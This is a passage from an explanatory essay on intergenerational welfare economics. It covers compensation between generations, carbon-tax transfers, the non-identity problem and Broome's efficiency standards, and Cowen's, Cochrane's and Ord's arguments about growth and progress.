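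The Authority pays each person alive at the time of the reform, or collects from them, whatever sum keeps them as well off as they would have been without the reform. It borrows to cover these payments, or lends if it has money left over. It then shares what remains among all later generations so that each gains in the same proportion. The payments are "lump sum" because a person cannot change them by working or saving more or less.

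Suppose R and every generation after R gain 40 from the project. The Authority borrows 10 to pay P and owes 15 by the time R is working. If R repaid all of it, R would have a net gain of 25 and each later generation would gain 40. Instead, the Authority collects 5 from R and borrows 10 to repay the rest. That debt grows to 15 in a generation, and the next generation also pays 5. If this continues, every generation from R onwards has a net gain of 35, and the Authority never pays off the debt.

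This is the compensation test applied to generations, with the payments included in the calculation. The model recalculates wages, prices and interest rates after each payment, so it avoids the mistake behind the Boadway paradox of assuming that compensation leaves prices unchanged. A real government would find the payments much harder to make. It knows more about when people were born than about how far they drive, but people born in the same year can lose very different amounts. It would also have to raise the money through taxes that affect how much people work.

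Kotlikoff and several co-authors later used calculations of this kind to study carbon taxes. They found that a carbon tax alone helps later generations and harms people alive when it starts, but that adding payments from later to earlier generations can make everyone better off.

### Carbon taxes that leave no generation worse off

Kübler, Scheidegger and Surbek (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Compute Constrained Optimal Carbon Tax Rules*, studied this question in a model where nobody knows how bad climate change will be. Twelve age groups are alive at any time. People start work at 20, retire at 60 and die at 80, and they care only about their own consumption. Production emits carbon dioxide, which warms the planet and reduces later output. Chance determines how quickly production becomes cleaner and the level of warming that triggers much larger damage.

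Kübler and colleagues model a government that taxes emissions at a rate that rises with the total emitted so far, and shares the revenue among people alive at the time. They looked for the tax that did most for forty cohorts, each made up of people who start work in the same five-year period. The earliest cohorts are near the end of their lives when the tax begins, and the latest start work almost 150 years later. In one version, the government shares the revenue by a fixed rule. In another, it can choose each age group's share, but no cohort may expect a worse life than it would have had without the tax.

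| | No carbon tax | Tax with a fixed sharing rule | Tax that leaves no cohort worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average warming after 150 years | about 3°C | about 2.7°C | just under 3°C |
| Average damage, as a share of output | 4% | about 3% | slightly under 4% |
| Largest loss to any cohort | – | up to 5% | about zero |
| Gain to the latest cohorts | – | 4.8% | nearly 1.4% |
| Gain across all cohorts | – | 1.6% | 0.42% |

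Gains and losses in welfare are expressed as changes in consumption, so a loss of 5 per cent is as bad as consuming 5 per cent less throughout life. Under the fixed rule, people who were already old when the tax began lost the most. Scheidegger (2026), one of the three, repeats the figure of about 5 per cent in the lecture notes *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* and concludes that carbon taxes need transfers. The size of the loss depends partly on the sharing rule, which gave the youngest group the largest share of the revenue and each older group 10 per cent less than the next younger one. The oldest people therefore received the least money, and they would not live to see much of the benefit.

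In this model, leaving no cohort worse off requires a much lower tax, and the total gain falls by about three-quarters. Most of the remaining benefit is insurance against disaster. In the worst 1 per cent of cases, damage is at least about 7 per cent of output, compared with 9 per cent without the tax. Cohorts already alive or born in the next ten years end up about as well off as they would have been without the tax. When Kübler and colleagues also let the tax respond to how polluting production was and how close the climate was to a tipping point, the total gain rose only to 0.45 per cent.

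The government in the model never borrows, so these results do not test the World Climate Bank. Each year's tax revenue goes to people alive that year, so nothing moves from R to P through debt, and the government can protect early cohorts only by keeping the tax low and giving them more of the revenue. A government that could also borrow would do at least as well, since it could choose not to, so the 0.42 per cent probably understates what payments between generations could achieve. But the model treats everyone born in the same period as identical, so it leaves out losses to particular groups, such as coal miners. It also ensures only that no cohort expects to lose when the tax begins, and a cohort that lives through a bad run of climate shocks may still end up worse off.

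*Climate uncertainty, financial frictions and constrained efficient carbon taxation* (2022) finds that transfers that do not vary with how the climate turns out generally cannot make the economy fully efficient. Suppose R's gain is equally likely to be 70 or 10, so the average is still 40. A fixed debt of 15 leaves R with a gain of 55 or a loss of 5. If the debt is instead 25 in the good case and 5 in the bad one, R gains either 45 or 5. Q still receives 15 on average, but now bears some of the risk and may want more interest in return.

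### Paying people who will lose later

Some projects benefit present people but harm later ones, as nuclear power does when it leaves dangerous waste. If capital earns 3 per cent a year, 52 invested today would cover a loss of 1,000 a century from now. But the fund would have to survive three or four generations who could spend it on themselves.

Robert Lind thought transfers between such generations were virtually impossible to arrange in either direction. Samida and Weisbach want critics to show that a fund is more vulnerable than the alternatives, and there is some reason to think it is more vulnerable than debt. When the government owes Q 15, Q is alive and can vote, sue and complain if the money does not arrive. For most of a century, nobody alive has a claim on the fund, because the people who set it up have died and the people who will need it are not yet born. Payments to later losers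 are therefore probably less secure than payments to present ones.

A fund that survives may also go to the wrong people. Parfit imagined a pollutant that would cause deformities in a few future people, whom nobody would compensate. Samida and Weisbach answer that a country can compensate its later citizens for the effects of large projects, and that treatment may become cheaper. But they treat each generation as a single party. If the present generation leaves an extra 1,000 to its successors, most of it will go to people the pollutant didn't harm, unless a later government finds the victims and pays them.

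### Payments that nobody makes

Samida and Weisbach accept that a project without an actual transfer is "merely Kaldor-Hicks efficient" and may not improve social welfare. Officials who choose projects usually cannot order the transfer. Samida and Weisbach cite the legal scholars Matthew Adler and Eric Posner, who knew of no American agency that could. Samida and Weisbach answer that any project large enough to affect whole generations will involve the legislature, which also controls taxes. If they are right, a legislature that approves such a project without a transfer does so by choice.

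Suppose the project goes ahead and nobody pays P. Q or the government could have covered P's loss of 10, and R would still have gained 25. As in the town of 1,000 people, the possibility of payment gives P no reason to accept the loss. If anything, P has a stronger complaint than someone whose loss no arrangement could have prevented. If the loss had been more than living people could cover, a defender of the project could at least have argued that R's gain was impossible without P's loss and was worth it.

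There can be good reasons not to pay P. For example, P may have been harming other people, as Broome and Foley think present emitters are. But that reason concerns P's conduct, and it would apply equally if payment were impossible. In practice, whether losers receive anything may depend more on their power to stop a project than on their conduct. Broome and Foley would compensate present emitters because the emitters' governments can block an agreement. The hand-loom weavers had done nothing wrong, but they went uncompensated because they could not stop the power loom.

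A payment to an earlier generation also has to arrive while its members are alive. In a calculation about reparations for slavery, Samida and Weisbach suppose that each harm was valued at $1,000 when it happened 250 years ago. With interest at 5 per cent, each claim would now be worth almost $200 million. A government could pay some of that to descendants, and might have good reasons to, but none of it would reach the people who were enslaved.

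## Comparing people who never live at the same time

The compensation test requires measuring each person's gain or loss in a common unit. This is fairly easy when bread becomes cheaper, because the families who buy it and the farmers who grow the wheat exist before and after the change, and their gains and losses can be measured in pounds. Comparison is harder over longer periods. Payments along a chain of overlapping generations avoid part of the difficulty, because each payment passes between two people who are alive at the same time. But a single total for the whole chain still requires adding up the gains and losses of people whose lives never overlap. A policy that lasts for a century also changes who is born, so many of the people it benefits would otherwise not have existed.

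### Finding a common unit

Economists cannot just add up different people's changes in utility, because multiplying one person's utility numbers by ten would leave that person's choices the same but make their gains count ten times as much. *Welfare Assessments with Heterogeneous Individuals* (Dávila and Schaab, 2022) therefore divides each person's change in utility by the utility that person would get from one more unit of consumption. If a policy raises someone's utility by 6 and another loaf of bread would raise it by 2, the policy is worth three loaves to them. Economists can then add up everyone's gains and losses in loaves.

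The method works only if everyone values the loaf. A loaf today is worth nothing to someone born in 2100, unless somebody can store or invest it for them, and a loaf in 2100 is worth nothing to someone who is old today. In these cases the method would have to divide a person's gain by zero, which gives no answer. Barcons, Dávila and Schaab (2026), in *Intergenerational Welfare Assessments*, call an economy demographically disconnected if its members are never all alive at the same time. Any society studied over much longer than a lifetime is disconnected in this sense, however many of its generations overlap.

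They find that only units based on perpetual consumption, meaning consumption at all dates, always allow meaningful comparisons in such an economy. One such unit might be an extra loaf every day from now on, forever. Everybody is alive for some of these loaves, so the unit is worth something to each person. A present value also puts sums from different dates into one unit, but unlike perpetual consumption, it relies on a return that people can earn by investing.

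### A gain that nobody can share

The simplest model Barcons and colleagues study is one Paul Samuelson published in 1958. Like Xu and Yoshihara's model, it has one young and one old person alive at each date. The version in HET Website's *Overlapping Generations* leaves out the youth of the person who is old at the start, date 0. Goods spoil, so nobody can save them, and a person's lifetime utility is the sum of the logarithms of their consumption when young and when old. The numbers below are invented.

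Suppose each person has 60 when young and 40 when old. If every young person gives 10 to the old person alive at the time, each later person has 50 in both periods of life, which they prefer, and the first old person gains 10 without having given anything. Everybody is better off, although the total amount of goods is the same. The scheme depends on another generation always following, because a last young person would give 10 and get nothing back. Shell, in *Overlapping Generations*, traces the failure of markets to reach an optimum in this model solely to its unbounded horizon.

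In the reverse case, each person has 40 when young and 60 when old. If the young person at date 0 gives 1 to the old person, they need an extra 1.54 in old age to be as well off as before, and the next young person has to provide it. That person then needs 2.4. The payments rise to 3.8, 6.4, 11.3 and 23.7, and the following young person would have to pay 87 out of an income of 40. Payments from old to young fail too, because each old person who gives something up must have been compensated by an earlier payment, and nobody can repay the first old person. The starting position is therefore Pareto efficient.

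The table shows how much utility different people in this economy get from one more unit of goods. The figures are multiplied by 120 to give whole numbers.

| | One more unit at date 0 | One more unit at date 1 | One more unit at every date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old person at date 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Young person at date 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Person born at date 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The first two columns contain zeros, so neither date can supply a unit for everyone, but the last column has none. Suppose the young person at date 0 gives the old person a small amount, counted as 1. The old person's utility rises by 2, which is what a unit of perpetual consumption is worth to someone alive for only one date, so the gain is 1 unit. The young person's utility falls by 3, or 0.6 of a unit. The net gain is 0.4 of a unit, so the transfer passes the compensation test, although it moved goods between two people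 in an economy that was already efficient.

Barcons and colleagues report as a new finding that changes from a Pareto efficient position can produce a Kaldor-Hicks gain. Economists usually take such a gain to mean that the winners could compensate the losers and still be ahead, but here they could not. To transfer 0.6 of a unit of perpetual consumption, the old person would have to hand over 0.6 at date 0 and again at every later date, but will be dead by date 1. The 0.6 handed over at date 0 is worth 1.8 to the young person, who has lost 3. Full compensation would require returning the whole amount.

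In the Boadway paradox, the sum of compensating variations gives the wrong answer because a large transfer changes prices. Here the transfer can be as small as we like and there is only one kind of good, but goods at different dates are not interchangeable, and people differ in when they can use them. Barcons and colleagues divide gains of this kind into a part from financial frictions and a part from demography. No loan would help the old person at date 0, who will not be alive to repay it, so the 0.4 seems to be entirely demographic.

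The size and even the sign of the gain depend on when the accounts begin. At date 1, a transfer from young to old raises the old person's total by only 0.4, because that person's youth is now in the accounts, and lowers the young person's by 0.6. This is a net loss of 0.2, although both people have the same incomes as their predecessors at date 0. If the accounts had started one date earlier, the original transfer would also have produced a loss of 0.2.

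This matters for pensions because Barcons and colleagues think Samuelson's model offers a new rationale for social security. With these incomes, a pension that ran for three dates would gain 0.4 in the first round and lose 0.2 in each of the next two, for a total of zero. If young and old each started with 50, which is also efficient, the first round of a small pension would gain 0.5 and later rounds would make almost no difference. The case for the pension would then depend on the first old person, who receives it without having paid in.

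An economist who wants the test to detect a surplus that society could share can instead ask how much the economy could lose with nobody worse off than before, as Baqaee and Burstein (2025) do in *Aggregate Efficiency with Heterogeneous Agents*. For the transfer at date 0, the answer is zero. I think this measure is the better guide for anyone who relies on the compensation test, because the test appeals to people by pointing to such a surplus. But under this measure, a sum of gains in a common unit, even the only kind of unit that works for everybody, no longer shows whether the surplus exists.

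### Comparing people of different ages

The choice of unit also matters among people who are alive together. *When Does Social Discounting Favor the Young?* (Buhai 2026) gives an example with one old person and two young ones. Society values an extra unit of goods at 6 if the old person gets it, 8 if the first young person does and 4 if the second does. Measured in goods, the first young person has the strongest claim and the second the weakest. The three people value an extra unit for themselves at 2, 4 and 1 respectively, perhaps because the first young person is short of money and the second is not. Dividing society's valuation by each person's own gives 3 for the old person, 2 for the first young person and 4 for the second, which reverses the order.

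A low discount rate therefore does not show that society favours the young. An economist can directly compare two people only if they are alike in every way that matters for the policy except age, and has to link everyone else through chains of such comparisons. Similarly, if dealers swap pounds for francs and francs for marks, we can work out what a pound is worth in marks, but not in yen if nobody trades any of the three currencies for yen.

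In Buhai's model economy, every direct comparison favoured the younger person. But the overall comparison of people aged 25 to 34 with people aged 45 to 54 favoured the older group under one way of fixing the rates between unlinked groups. It favoured the younger group when Buhai used only the largest set of linked people, and gave no result when the rates were left open.

### Who would have been born

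Even with an agreed unit, an economist has to compare each person's situation with the one they would otherwise have been in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains that almost any difference in the timing of a conception would very probably have brought a different sperm to the egg and produced a different child. Derek Parfit gave the example of a British miners' strike in 1974 that made television close down an hour early, which affected the timing of thousands of conceptions. He asked how many of us could truly claim we would have been born if "railways and motor cars had never been invented".

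The non-identity problem is the difficulty of comparing outcomes in which different people exist. In *The Wellbeing of Future Generations*, Broome expects a policy such as a carbon tax to change who is born, so that within a few generations nobody alive would have existed without it. The power loom must have had a similar effect, since it moved work from homes to factories and so changed where people lived, whom they met and when they had children. Most British people alive in 1900 would probably never have existed without it.

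The compensating variation is undefined for people who would not have existed without the change, because they have no earlier level of welfare to return to. The British of 1900 were richer than the British of 1900 would have been without power looms, but these are two different groups of people. The weavers existed either way, so their losses are still clear. A project that costs 100 now and pays 1,000 in a century makes the people who pay for it worse off, but it probably doesn't make the recipients better off than they would have been without it.

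The same reasoning weakens some complaints against earlier generations. Suppose we keep polluting, and someone living 150 years from now has a harder life as a result. That person would not have been born if we had polluted less. If they had a right not to be harmed by us, we could have respected it only by preventing them from existing, and Broome finds it hard to believe in rights like that. He allows that such rights may exist, or that we may owe a duty to a future generation as a whole, whoever its members turn out to be. But he thinks our duties to future people are more likely to be duties to do good, and that these can be just as strict.

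### Whose preferences count

The Pareto rule also requires the same people to exist in both of the situations being compared. When the populations differ, someone has to decide whose preferences count. Broome examines several versions of the rule, each comparing whole worlds, meaning complete histories of everything past, present and future.

One version considers the people who would exist in the new world. World A dominates world B "from above" if at least one person in A prefers A to B and nobody in A prefers B. But people may well prefer the world in which they exist. If everyone in a world with power looms prefers it to a world without looms, and everyone in the world without looms prefers theirs, each world dominates the other. This resembles Scitovsky's reversals, but it can happen without any change in prices.

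Dominance "from below" uses the preferences of the people in the old world instead. A dominates B from below if at least one person in B would prefer A and nobody in B prefers B. Broome thinks contradictions may be rarer here, because people tend to adapt to their circumstances and like their own world more than outsiders do, so two populations are unlikely to envy each other. But under this version, economists have no reason to think that pollution is wasteful. Cutting pollution would help the people of a polluted world if the same people still existed, but it changes who is born, so some of those who would have gained will not exist in the cleaner world.

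A third approach, which Broome calls narrow dominance, counts only the people who exist in both worlds. Suppose 99 people in world B have excellent lives and one person has a middling one. In world A that person is slightly better off, but the other 99 are replaced by 99 different people with bad lives. The only person who exists in both worlds prefers A, so A narrowly dominates B.

Narrow dominance can also rank worlds in a circle. Suppose there are three possible people, Ann, Ben and Cara, and two kinds of life, e and f, and everyone prefers f. Broome writes the three worlds as (e, f, Ω), (Ω, e, f) and (f, Ω, e), where Ω means that the person does not exist.

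| World | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e | f | does not exist |
| 2 | does not exist | e | f |
| 3 | f | does not exist | e |

Only Ben exists in both world 1 and world 2, and he does better in world 1 (f) than in world 2 (e), so world 1 dominates world 2. Only Cara exists in both world 2 and world 3, and she does better in world 2, so world 2 dominates world 3. Only Ann exists in both world 3 and world 1, and she does better in world 3, so world 3 dominates world 1. A government that followed this rule would approve of moving from world 3 to world 2, then to world 1, and then back to world 3.

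### Matching people one to one

The three worlds contain the same lives, one of each kind, and differ only in who lives them. The circle disappears if we ignore who lives which life. Broome considers a rule that does this, which he calls Suppes dominance after the philosopher Patrick Suppes. World A dominates world B if we can pair each person in A with one in B so that everyone in A is at least as well off as their partner and somebody is better off. Under this rule, worlds 1, 2 and 3 are equally good, and a world in which both people had f would dominate all of them.

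This rule is plausible within its limits, but it is not enough to defend the economists' claim that unpriced pollution is wasteful and that governments could correct it without anyone making a sacrifice. Broome objects that wellbeing depends on people's natures as well as their circumstances. He imagines that cutting emissions leads to the birth of some congenitally grumpy people.

Suppose three people in the polluted world each have a wellbeing of 60. In the clean world, two people have 80, and the third has a temperament that keeps them from ever rising above 50. However we pair people across the two worlds, the third person has less than their partner, so the clean world does not dominate. If every alternative contains such a person, the polluted world counts as efficient even if the pollution was wasteful. It is unlikely that every alternative does, but nobody can rule it out. The rule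 also cannot compare worlds with different numbers of people, because somebody would be left without a partner.

### Guaranteeing resources instead

Broome's own solution still uses the preferences of living people and of anyone else who will exist whatever we do. For everyone else, it considers only the resources they receive. World A "constrained dominates" world B if at least one living person prefers A, no living person prefers B, and later people as a group receive resources at least as beneficial as those they receive in B. A world is constrained efficient if no possible world constrained dominates it.

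In the simplest version, later people must get at least as much of every good. Some pollution is wasteful even by this standard, because living people also suffer from it and could pay one another to pollute less, leaving later people the same goods and cleaner air. But this version misses most of the waste in a case like climate change, where the main choice is between leaving later people more machinery and a cleaner atmosphere.

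Suppose living people plan to leave 100 units of machinery and 10 units of pollution. Each unit of pollution harms later people as much as losing 3 units of machinery would, and preventing it uses 1 unit that would otherwise have gone into machinery. If living people prevent 5 units of pollution, later people get 95 units of machinery and 5 of pollution. They lose 5 units of machinery and gain the equivalent of 15, but under the simplest version this is not an equally good legacy, because there is less machinery. Living people could keep 6 more units for themselves, and later people would still be ahead by 4.

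To allow such exchanges, Broome accepts any legacy that could be shared among the later people of world B so that none of them would prefer what they had before. He proves in *Appendix to 'Efficiency and future generations'* that, under certain assumptions, this test gives the same results as the ordinary Pareto rule for a fixed population. In effect, the economist works out what would be efficient if the same people would be born whatever we did.

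Constrained dominance avoids both the contradictions and the circles. The living people are the same in every world, so if they prefer A to B, they cannot also prefer B to A. The economists' claim that unpriced pollution leaves room for improvement also holds, under any reasonable way of judging later people's resources. The claim that a price on pollution makes the economy efficient holds only if we judge those resources by later people's expected preferences. Broome could not prove in general that a series of improvements ends in a world that is possible, although the series can come as close to efficiency as we like.

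On Broome's standard, the project that costs 100 and pays 1,000 is an improvement only if the living people who pay for it receive compensation. If they borrow the 100 at 2 per cent, living people lose nothing and later people still inherit more. Without the loan, the project fails because some living people prefer the world without it. For living people, Broome's standard is therefore stricter than the compensation test. For later people the two are much the same, because Broome's standard requires only that they could share the resources in a way that harmed nobody, not that they will.

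### What later people could still lose

Broome describes the drawbacks of this solution. The standard protects the total that later people receive but doesn't ensure that any of them is better off. Suppose that 10 later people would share 100 units without a policy, and 20 would share 110 units with it. The policy passes if living people like it, although each later person has 5.5 units instead of 10. Later people could also be more miserable by nature, and every one of them might be worse off than the people who would otherwise have lived.

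The standard also judges a legacy by the preferences of people who may never exist. In the machinery example, the figure of 3 units for each unit of pollution reflects the preferences of the later people of the original world. The people who are actually born may care less about clean air and more about machinery. We have to guess at both sets of preferences, because neither group is alive now.

Whether 20 people with 5.5 each are better off as a group than 10 people with 10 each depends on how we value adding people to the world. Broome discusses one family of theories with a neutral level of wellbeing, at which adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse. The value of a population is then the total amount by which its members' wellbeing exceeds that level. If wellbeing equals the units each person has and the neutral level is 0, the larger population is worth 110 and the smaller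 one 100. If the neutral level is 2, the larger population is worth 70 and the smaller one 80. The ranking reverses when the neutral level rises above 1, and Broome thinks the level may not have a precise value.

Economists who study birth rates face a similar choice between standards of efficiency. *Efficiency with endogenous population growth*, by Pérez-Nievas, describes Schoonbroodt and Tertilt's result that economies are inefficient when limits on transfers between parents and children are binding. The result holds under one standard in use, but under the standard Golosov, Jones and Tertilt proposed in 2007, it also requires the assumption that new lives always increase social welfare.

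## The case that growth outweighs present losses

Comparing people who never live at the same time is hardest when their lives are about equally good, and easier when one society is several times richer than the other. Growth can open a gap that wide within a century, since income multiplies by about 2.7 at 1 per cent a year and by about 7.2 at 2 per cent. Suppose a country could move from the first rate to the second by permanently giving up a tenth of its income each year. For about eleven years, its people would have less to spend than they would have had otherwise. After a century, they would have 2.4 times as much, even after giving up the tenth.

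The economist Tyler Cowen, who wrote with Parfit about Cleopatra's dessert, built an ethical theory around this arithmetic in *Stubborn Attachments* (2018). The title refers to attachments to sustainable economic growth and absolute human rights.

### Cowen's argument

Cowen (2019), in *The Case for the Longer Term*, starts from the problem of weighing some people's gains against other people's losses, which led Kaldor to the compensation test. He finds the comparison fairly easy when one society is much wealthier, because he thinks almost everybody is better off living there. Denmark today, for example, is a better place to live than Denmark in 1930. If the much wealthier society is better, he argues, we can endorse the choices that lead to it, which are those that raise the rate of sustainable growth. He writes that if the American economy had grown one percentage point more slowly each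 year from 1870 to 1990, Americans in 1990 would have had Mexico's standard of living.

The argument depends on counting later people's wellbeing about as much as ours. Cowen asks only that the chance of a far better future have "decisive weight" in what we choose now. He does not insist on a discount rate of exactly zero for wellbeing, and he accepts that firms should discount money.

Cowen also measures wealth more broadly than GDP does. His measure, Wealth Plus, adds leisure and social conditions such as health, and accounts for environmental damage. A Cato Institute reviewer of *Stubborn Attachments* objects that Cowen expects everybody to agree on what Wealth Plus means, although the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that people's differing preferences generally cannot yield one consistent ranking for society. The objection matters less for large differences than for small ones. Denmark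 today is ahead of Denmark in 1930 on nearly every component, so the weight given to each one hardly matters. But the weights would determine whether a policy that raised pay by 2 per cent and took away a week's holiday increased Wealth Plus.

Cowen sets two limits on the pursuit of growth. Governments must not violate absolute rights, even to make the country richer. Growth must also be sustainable, so a boom that ended in environmental collapse or nuclear war would not count. He thinks growth and stability usually go together. He said in *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments* (Conversations with Tyler, 2018) that a society that stays poor is likely to be conquered, and that many past societies collapsed because they were too poor to cope with drought.

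### How this differs from the compensation test

A change passes the compensation test if it leaves any surplus, however small or brief. Cowen's argument is about gaps so large that he thinks reasonable people will not dispute them. In a talk that Foresight Institute's *Stubborn Attachments* summarises, he said that cost-benefit analysis suits static questions and gives no grand picture of a social system. He compares the lives of different people directly, which Robbins said economists could do only by making an ethical assumption. He does not claim that the winners could pay the losers, or rely on Hicks's claim that the losers will probably gain in time, though most hand-loom weavers did not.

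The two approaches can disagree about the project that costs 100 now and pays 1,000 in a century. At a 3 per cent discount rate the project fails the test, whatever people would do with the 100 instead. Cowen would probably also reject it if they would invest the money, since the country would end up richer without the project, but he has a reason to accept it if they would spend the money on themselves.

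Cowen's approach also handles the non-identity problem better, because it ranks whole societies regardless of whether any particular person gained. He conceded on Conversations with Tyler that this makes his argument "a little oddly collectivist".

### Faster growth, a higher level or an earlier start

Cowen's figures describe a lasting rise in the growth rate, but a change can also improve the future less dramatically, by raising income once without changing the growth rate or by making the same progress happen some years sooner. The table starts with an income of 100 that would grow by 1 per cent a year without any change.

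| Years from now | No change | Same progress, five years sooner | Income raised once by 10% | Growth raised to 2% for good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | 116 | 122 | 122 |
| 50 | 164 | 173 | 181 | 269 |
| 100 | 270 | 284 | 298 | 724 |

After ten years, the higher growth rate and the single rise of 10 per cent have added almost the same amount to income. After a century, the higher growth rate has added 454, the single rise 27, and the five-year head start 14.

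Most reforms that economists recommend, such as removing a tariff or simplifying building permits, probably raise income once rather than permanently raising its growth rate. When a critic objected to presenting such reforms as growth policies, Cochrane (2015) replied in *Smith meet Jones* that China had only removed barriers and copied what richer countries already did, yet its income per person rose from $955 in 2000 to $7,594 in 2014. Inflation and a stronger currency account for part of that rise, but it was still very large.

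Cochrane also doubted that any policy can raise the growth rate for good. He used a model by the economist Chad Jones in which growth comes from new ideas:

new ideas per year = δ × (number of researchers) × Aᶲ

Here A is the stock of existing ideas, δ is a constant, and φ measures how much old ideas help people find new ones. Earlier models set φ at 1. Each researcher then adds a fixed percentage to the stock, so moving more people into research raises growth permanently. But those models also imply that growth should have risen from 2 per cent to 7 per cent a year as world population went from 2 billion in 1927 to 7 billion, and growth in the leading economies stayed fairly steady. Jones therefore set φ below 1, which gives:

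long-run growth of income per person = σn / (1 − φ)

where n is the growth rate of the population and σ measures how strongly ideas raise output. The share of people who do research does not appear in this formula, so moving people into research changes the level of income but not its long-run growth.

The change in the level of income can still be large. Suppose the population grows by 1 per cent a year, φ is one half and σ is 1, so income per person grows by 2 per cent a year. If the country doubles the share of its people who do research, growth jumps to 4 per cent and then slowly falls back towards 2 per cent. After a century, growth is still about 2.5 per cent and income per person is about 2.7 times what it would have been without the change, if we ignore what the new researchers would otherwise have produced. That ratio never exceeds four. If growth had stayed at 4 per cent, the ratio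 would be more than seven after a century and would keep rising.

Cochrane concludes that the line between level effects and growth effects is blurred, and Cowen called the post excellent in Marginal Revolution's *Level effects vs. growth rate effects* (2015). This preserves much of Cowen's case, but defenders of a policy have to estimate how much it will affect income and cannot just appeal to compound growth. In Jones's model, long-run growth also stops if the population stops growing, and Cowen expects world population to level off and then decline. He also said on Conversations with Tyler that we would all live in extreme poverty if people had accepted growth a percentage point lower over the last thousand years. Growth of 1 per cent a year for that long would have multiplied income about 21,000 times, so average growth must have been far below 1 per cent, and nobody could have sustained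 a one-point lead.

### Bringing progress forward

The smallest gain in the table may be the most common. If someone else would have built a practical power loom ten years later, the people who built the first one gave Britain a ten-year head start, and only that head start can help justify the weavers' losses. In the chapter *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord warns that many apparent increases in the speed of progress are head starts of this kind. Farming began independently in at least five parts of the world, so the first farmers probably only brought it forward. Scholars still disagree about whether the Industrial Revolution would have happened anyway.

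In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay for the research group Forethought, Ord asks what we would gain if every kind of progress moved a year ahead. The answer depends on whether this also brings forward the end of humanity. Suppose the quality of life in five successive periods is 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, for a total of 15, and then humanity dies out. If progress moves one period ahead and an asteroid still strikes on the same date, the sequence becomes 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, for a total of 20, because people have swapped a period at 1 for a period at 6. But if progress itself leads to the end, for example through a weapon that sooner or later kills everyone, the end also comes one period earlier. The sequence is then 2, 3, 4 and 5, for a total of 14, and the only effect is to lose the first period, which people would have enjoyed.

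Let v₀ be the value of a year of human life as a whole now, v_τ its value at the end and δt the number of years by which progress moves ahead. Ord shows that the gain is approximately:

(v_τ − v₀) × δt, if the date of the end is fixed

−v₀ × δt, if the end moves too

Neither formula includes the length of humanity's future. If a year is worth 1 now and 6 at the end, a one-year head start is worth 5, whether humanity lasts a thousand years or a million. A permanent improvement that adds 0.1 to the value of every year would be worth 100 over a thousand years and 100,000 over a million.

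Ord argues that historians can show how much progress has improved people's lives without showing whether it will shorten humanity's future. He does not claim that progress is bad, say which kind of end to humanity is more likely, or challenge the argument that progress is better than stagnation. He allows that a head start might help even when progress leads to humanity's end, if it let people skip a year of some other danger.

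Cowen requires growth to be sustainable in order to exclude the bad case, but we can't apply that requirement without knowing which case we are in. His own forecast is uncomfortably close to the bad one. He said on Conversations with Tyler that the ability to control large amounts of energy brings powerful weapons, that these weapons will eventually spread, and that he expects the world to end before humanity reaches its limits.

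Two decades earlier, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had compared the value of faster technological development with that of human survival. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimated that our region of the universe could support so many people that each second of delay in settling it loses more than ten trillion potential lives. Bostrom nevertheless concluded that a utilitarian who wants the largest total of wellbeing should put safety far above speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while our choices can bring settlement forward by only years or decades, so cutting the risk of extinction or permanent collapse by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

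He made an exception for utilitarians who care only about people who exist now or will exist anyway. They would also want current people to live long enough to enjoy the new technology, so they would have to balance speed against safety.

### Whether a sacrifice buys growth

Cowen's argument justifies a particular loss only if the loss makes the country richer in the long run. He says economists know fairly well which policies damage growth but know much less about which ones raise it. In his simplified example, the best idea has a 2 per cent chance of being right, while each of its rivals has a 1 per cent chance. He would back the best idea without being dogmatic.

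Cochrane's evidence supports this mixture of confidence and doubt. He compared countries' income per person with a World Bank measure of how easy it is to do business there, and extended the trend to an imaginary country with the world's best score on every item. Its income would be $163,000 per person, against $53,000 in the United States. He admits that the exercise is simplistic, and rich countries may be able to afford better institutions. The contrast between North and South Korea is stronger evidence because the two began as one country. It shows that terrible institutions ruin an economy, but is little help in judging whether a rich country would grow faster if it cut unemployment benefits, for example.

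Some sacrifices may add nothing to growth. The political scientist Jack Donnelly compared Brazil with South Korea and concluded that countries can develop rapidly without giving up social and economic equity. Other countries may also have had ways to grow with smaller losses, and any such alternative would weaken the case for accepting larger ones.

The philosopher Agnes Callard raised a broader doubt in *About this Issue*, a Cato Unbound symposium on Cowen's book. She compared helping people in the distant future to choosing a gift for a teenager last seen as a toddler, since we cannot help people without knowing how they live. She thinks this ignorance pushes Cowen towards keeping things roughly as they are. Cowen replies that good institutions will benefit people in many different futures, even if we cannot foresee any of them in detail, and that current policies are far from those that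 would maximise growth.

He thinks the weakest point of his book is the possibility that progress does not last. If gains tend to fade, a sacrifice for people in the distant future may never benefit them. He answers that even if progress had a 37 per cent chance of reversing, the 63 per cent chance that it lasts would still dominate. The same calculation would favour a policy with a very small chance of raising growth, because the possible gain is so large. But such a policy usually has some chance of slowing growth too, and if the two chances are equal, the gains and losses roughly cancel and only the present sacrifice is certain.

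### Whether wellbeing keeps pace with income

Cowen relies partly on surveys in which richer people within a country say they are much happier than poorer people. The pattern is weaker between countries, and he suspects this is because people in different countries use the same words differently. He notes that Kenyans report being fairly content with their health care because they are used to a lower standard. Surveys also leave out everyone who died for lack of a medicine that a richer society would have invented. Cowen's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, thought it was still unclear how much extra wealth raises happiness today.

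Even if wellbeing always rises with income, it probably rises more slowly. Suppose it follows the logarithm of income, as in the formula that Kanbur sets out. Raising growth from 1 to 2 per cent would then give someone a century from now an income of 724 instead of 270, which is still a large gain, equivalent to a rise from 100 to 268 for someone today. On the same scale, a weaver whose income halves loses 0.69. A person in a century gains 0.99 from the higher growth rate, 0.10 from the single rise of 10 per cent and 0.05 from the five-year head start. Comparing one year of each person's life, one future person's gain outweighs the weaver's loss in the first case. It takes seven people in the second case and fourteen in the third, and more if benefits to richer people should count for less than the logarithm implies.

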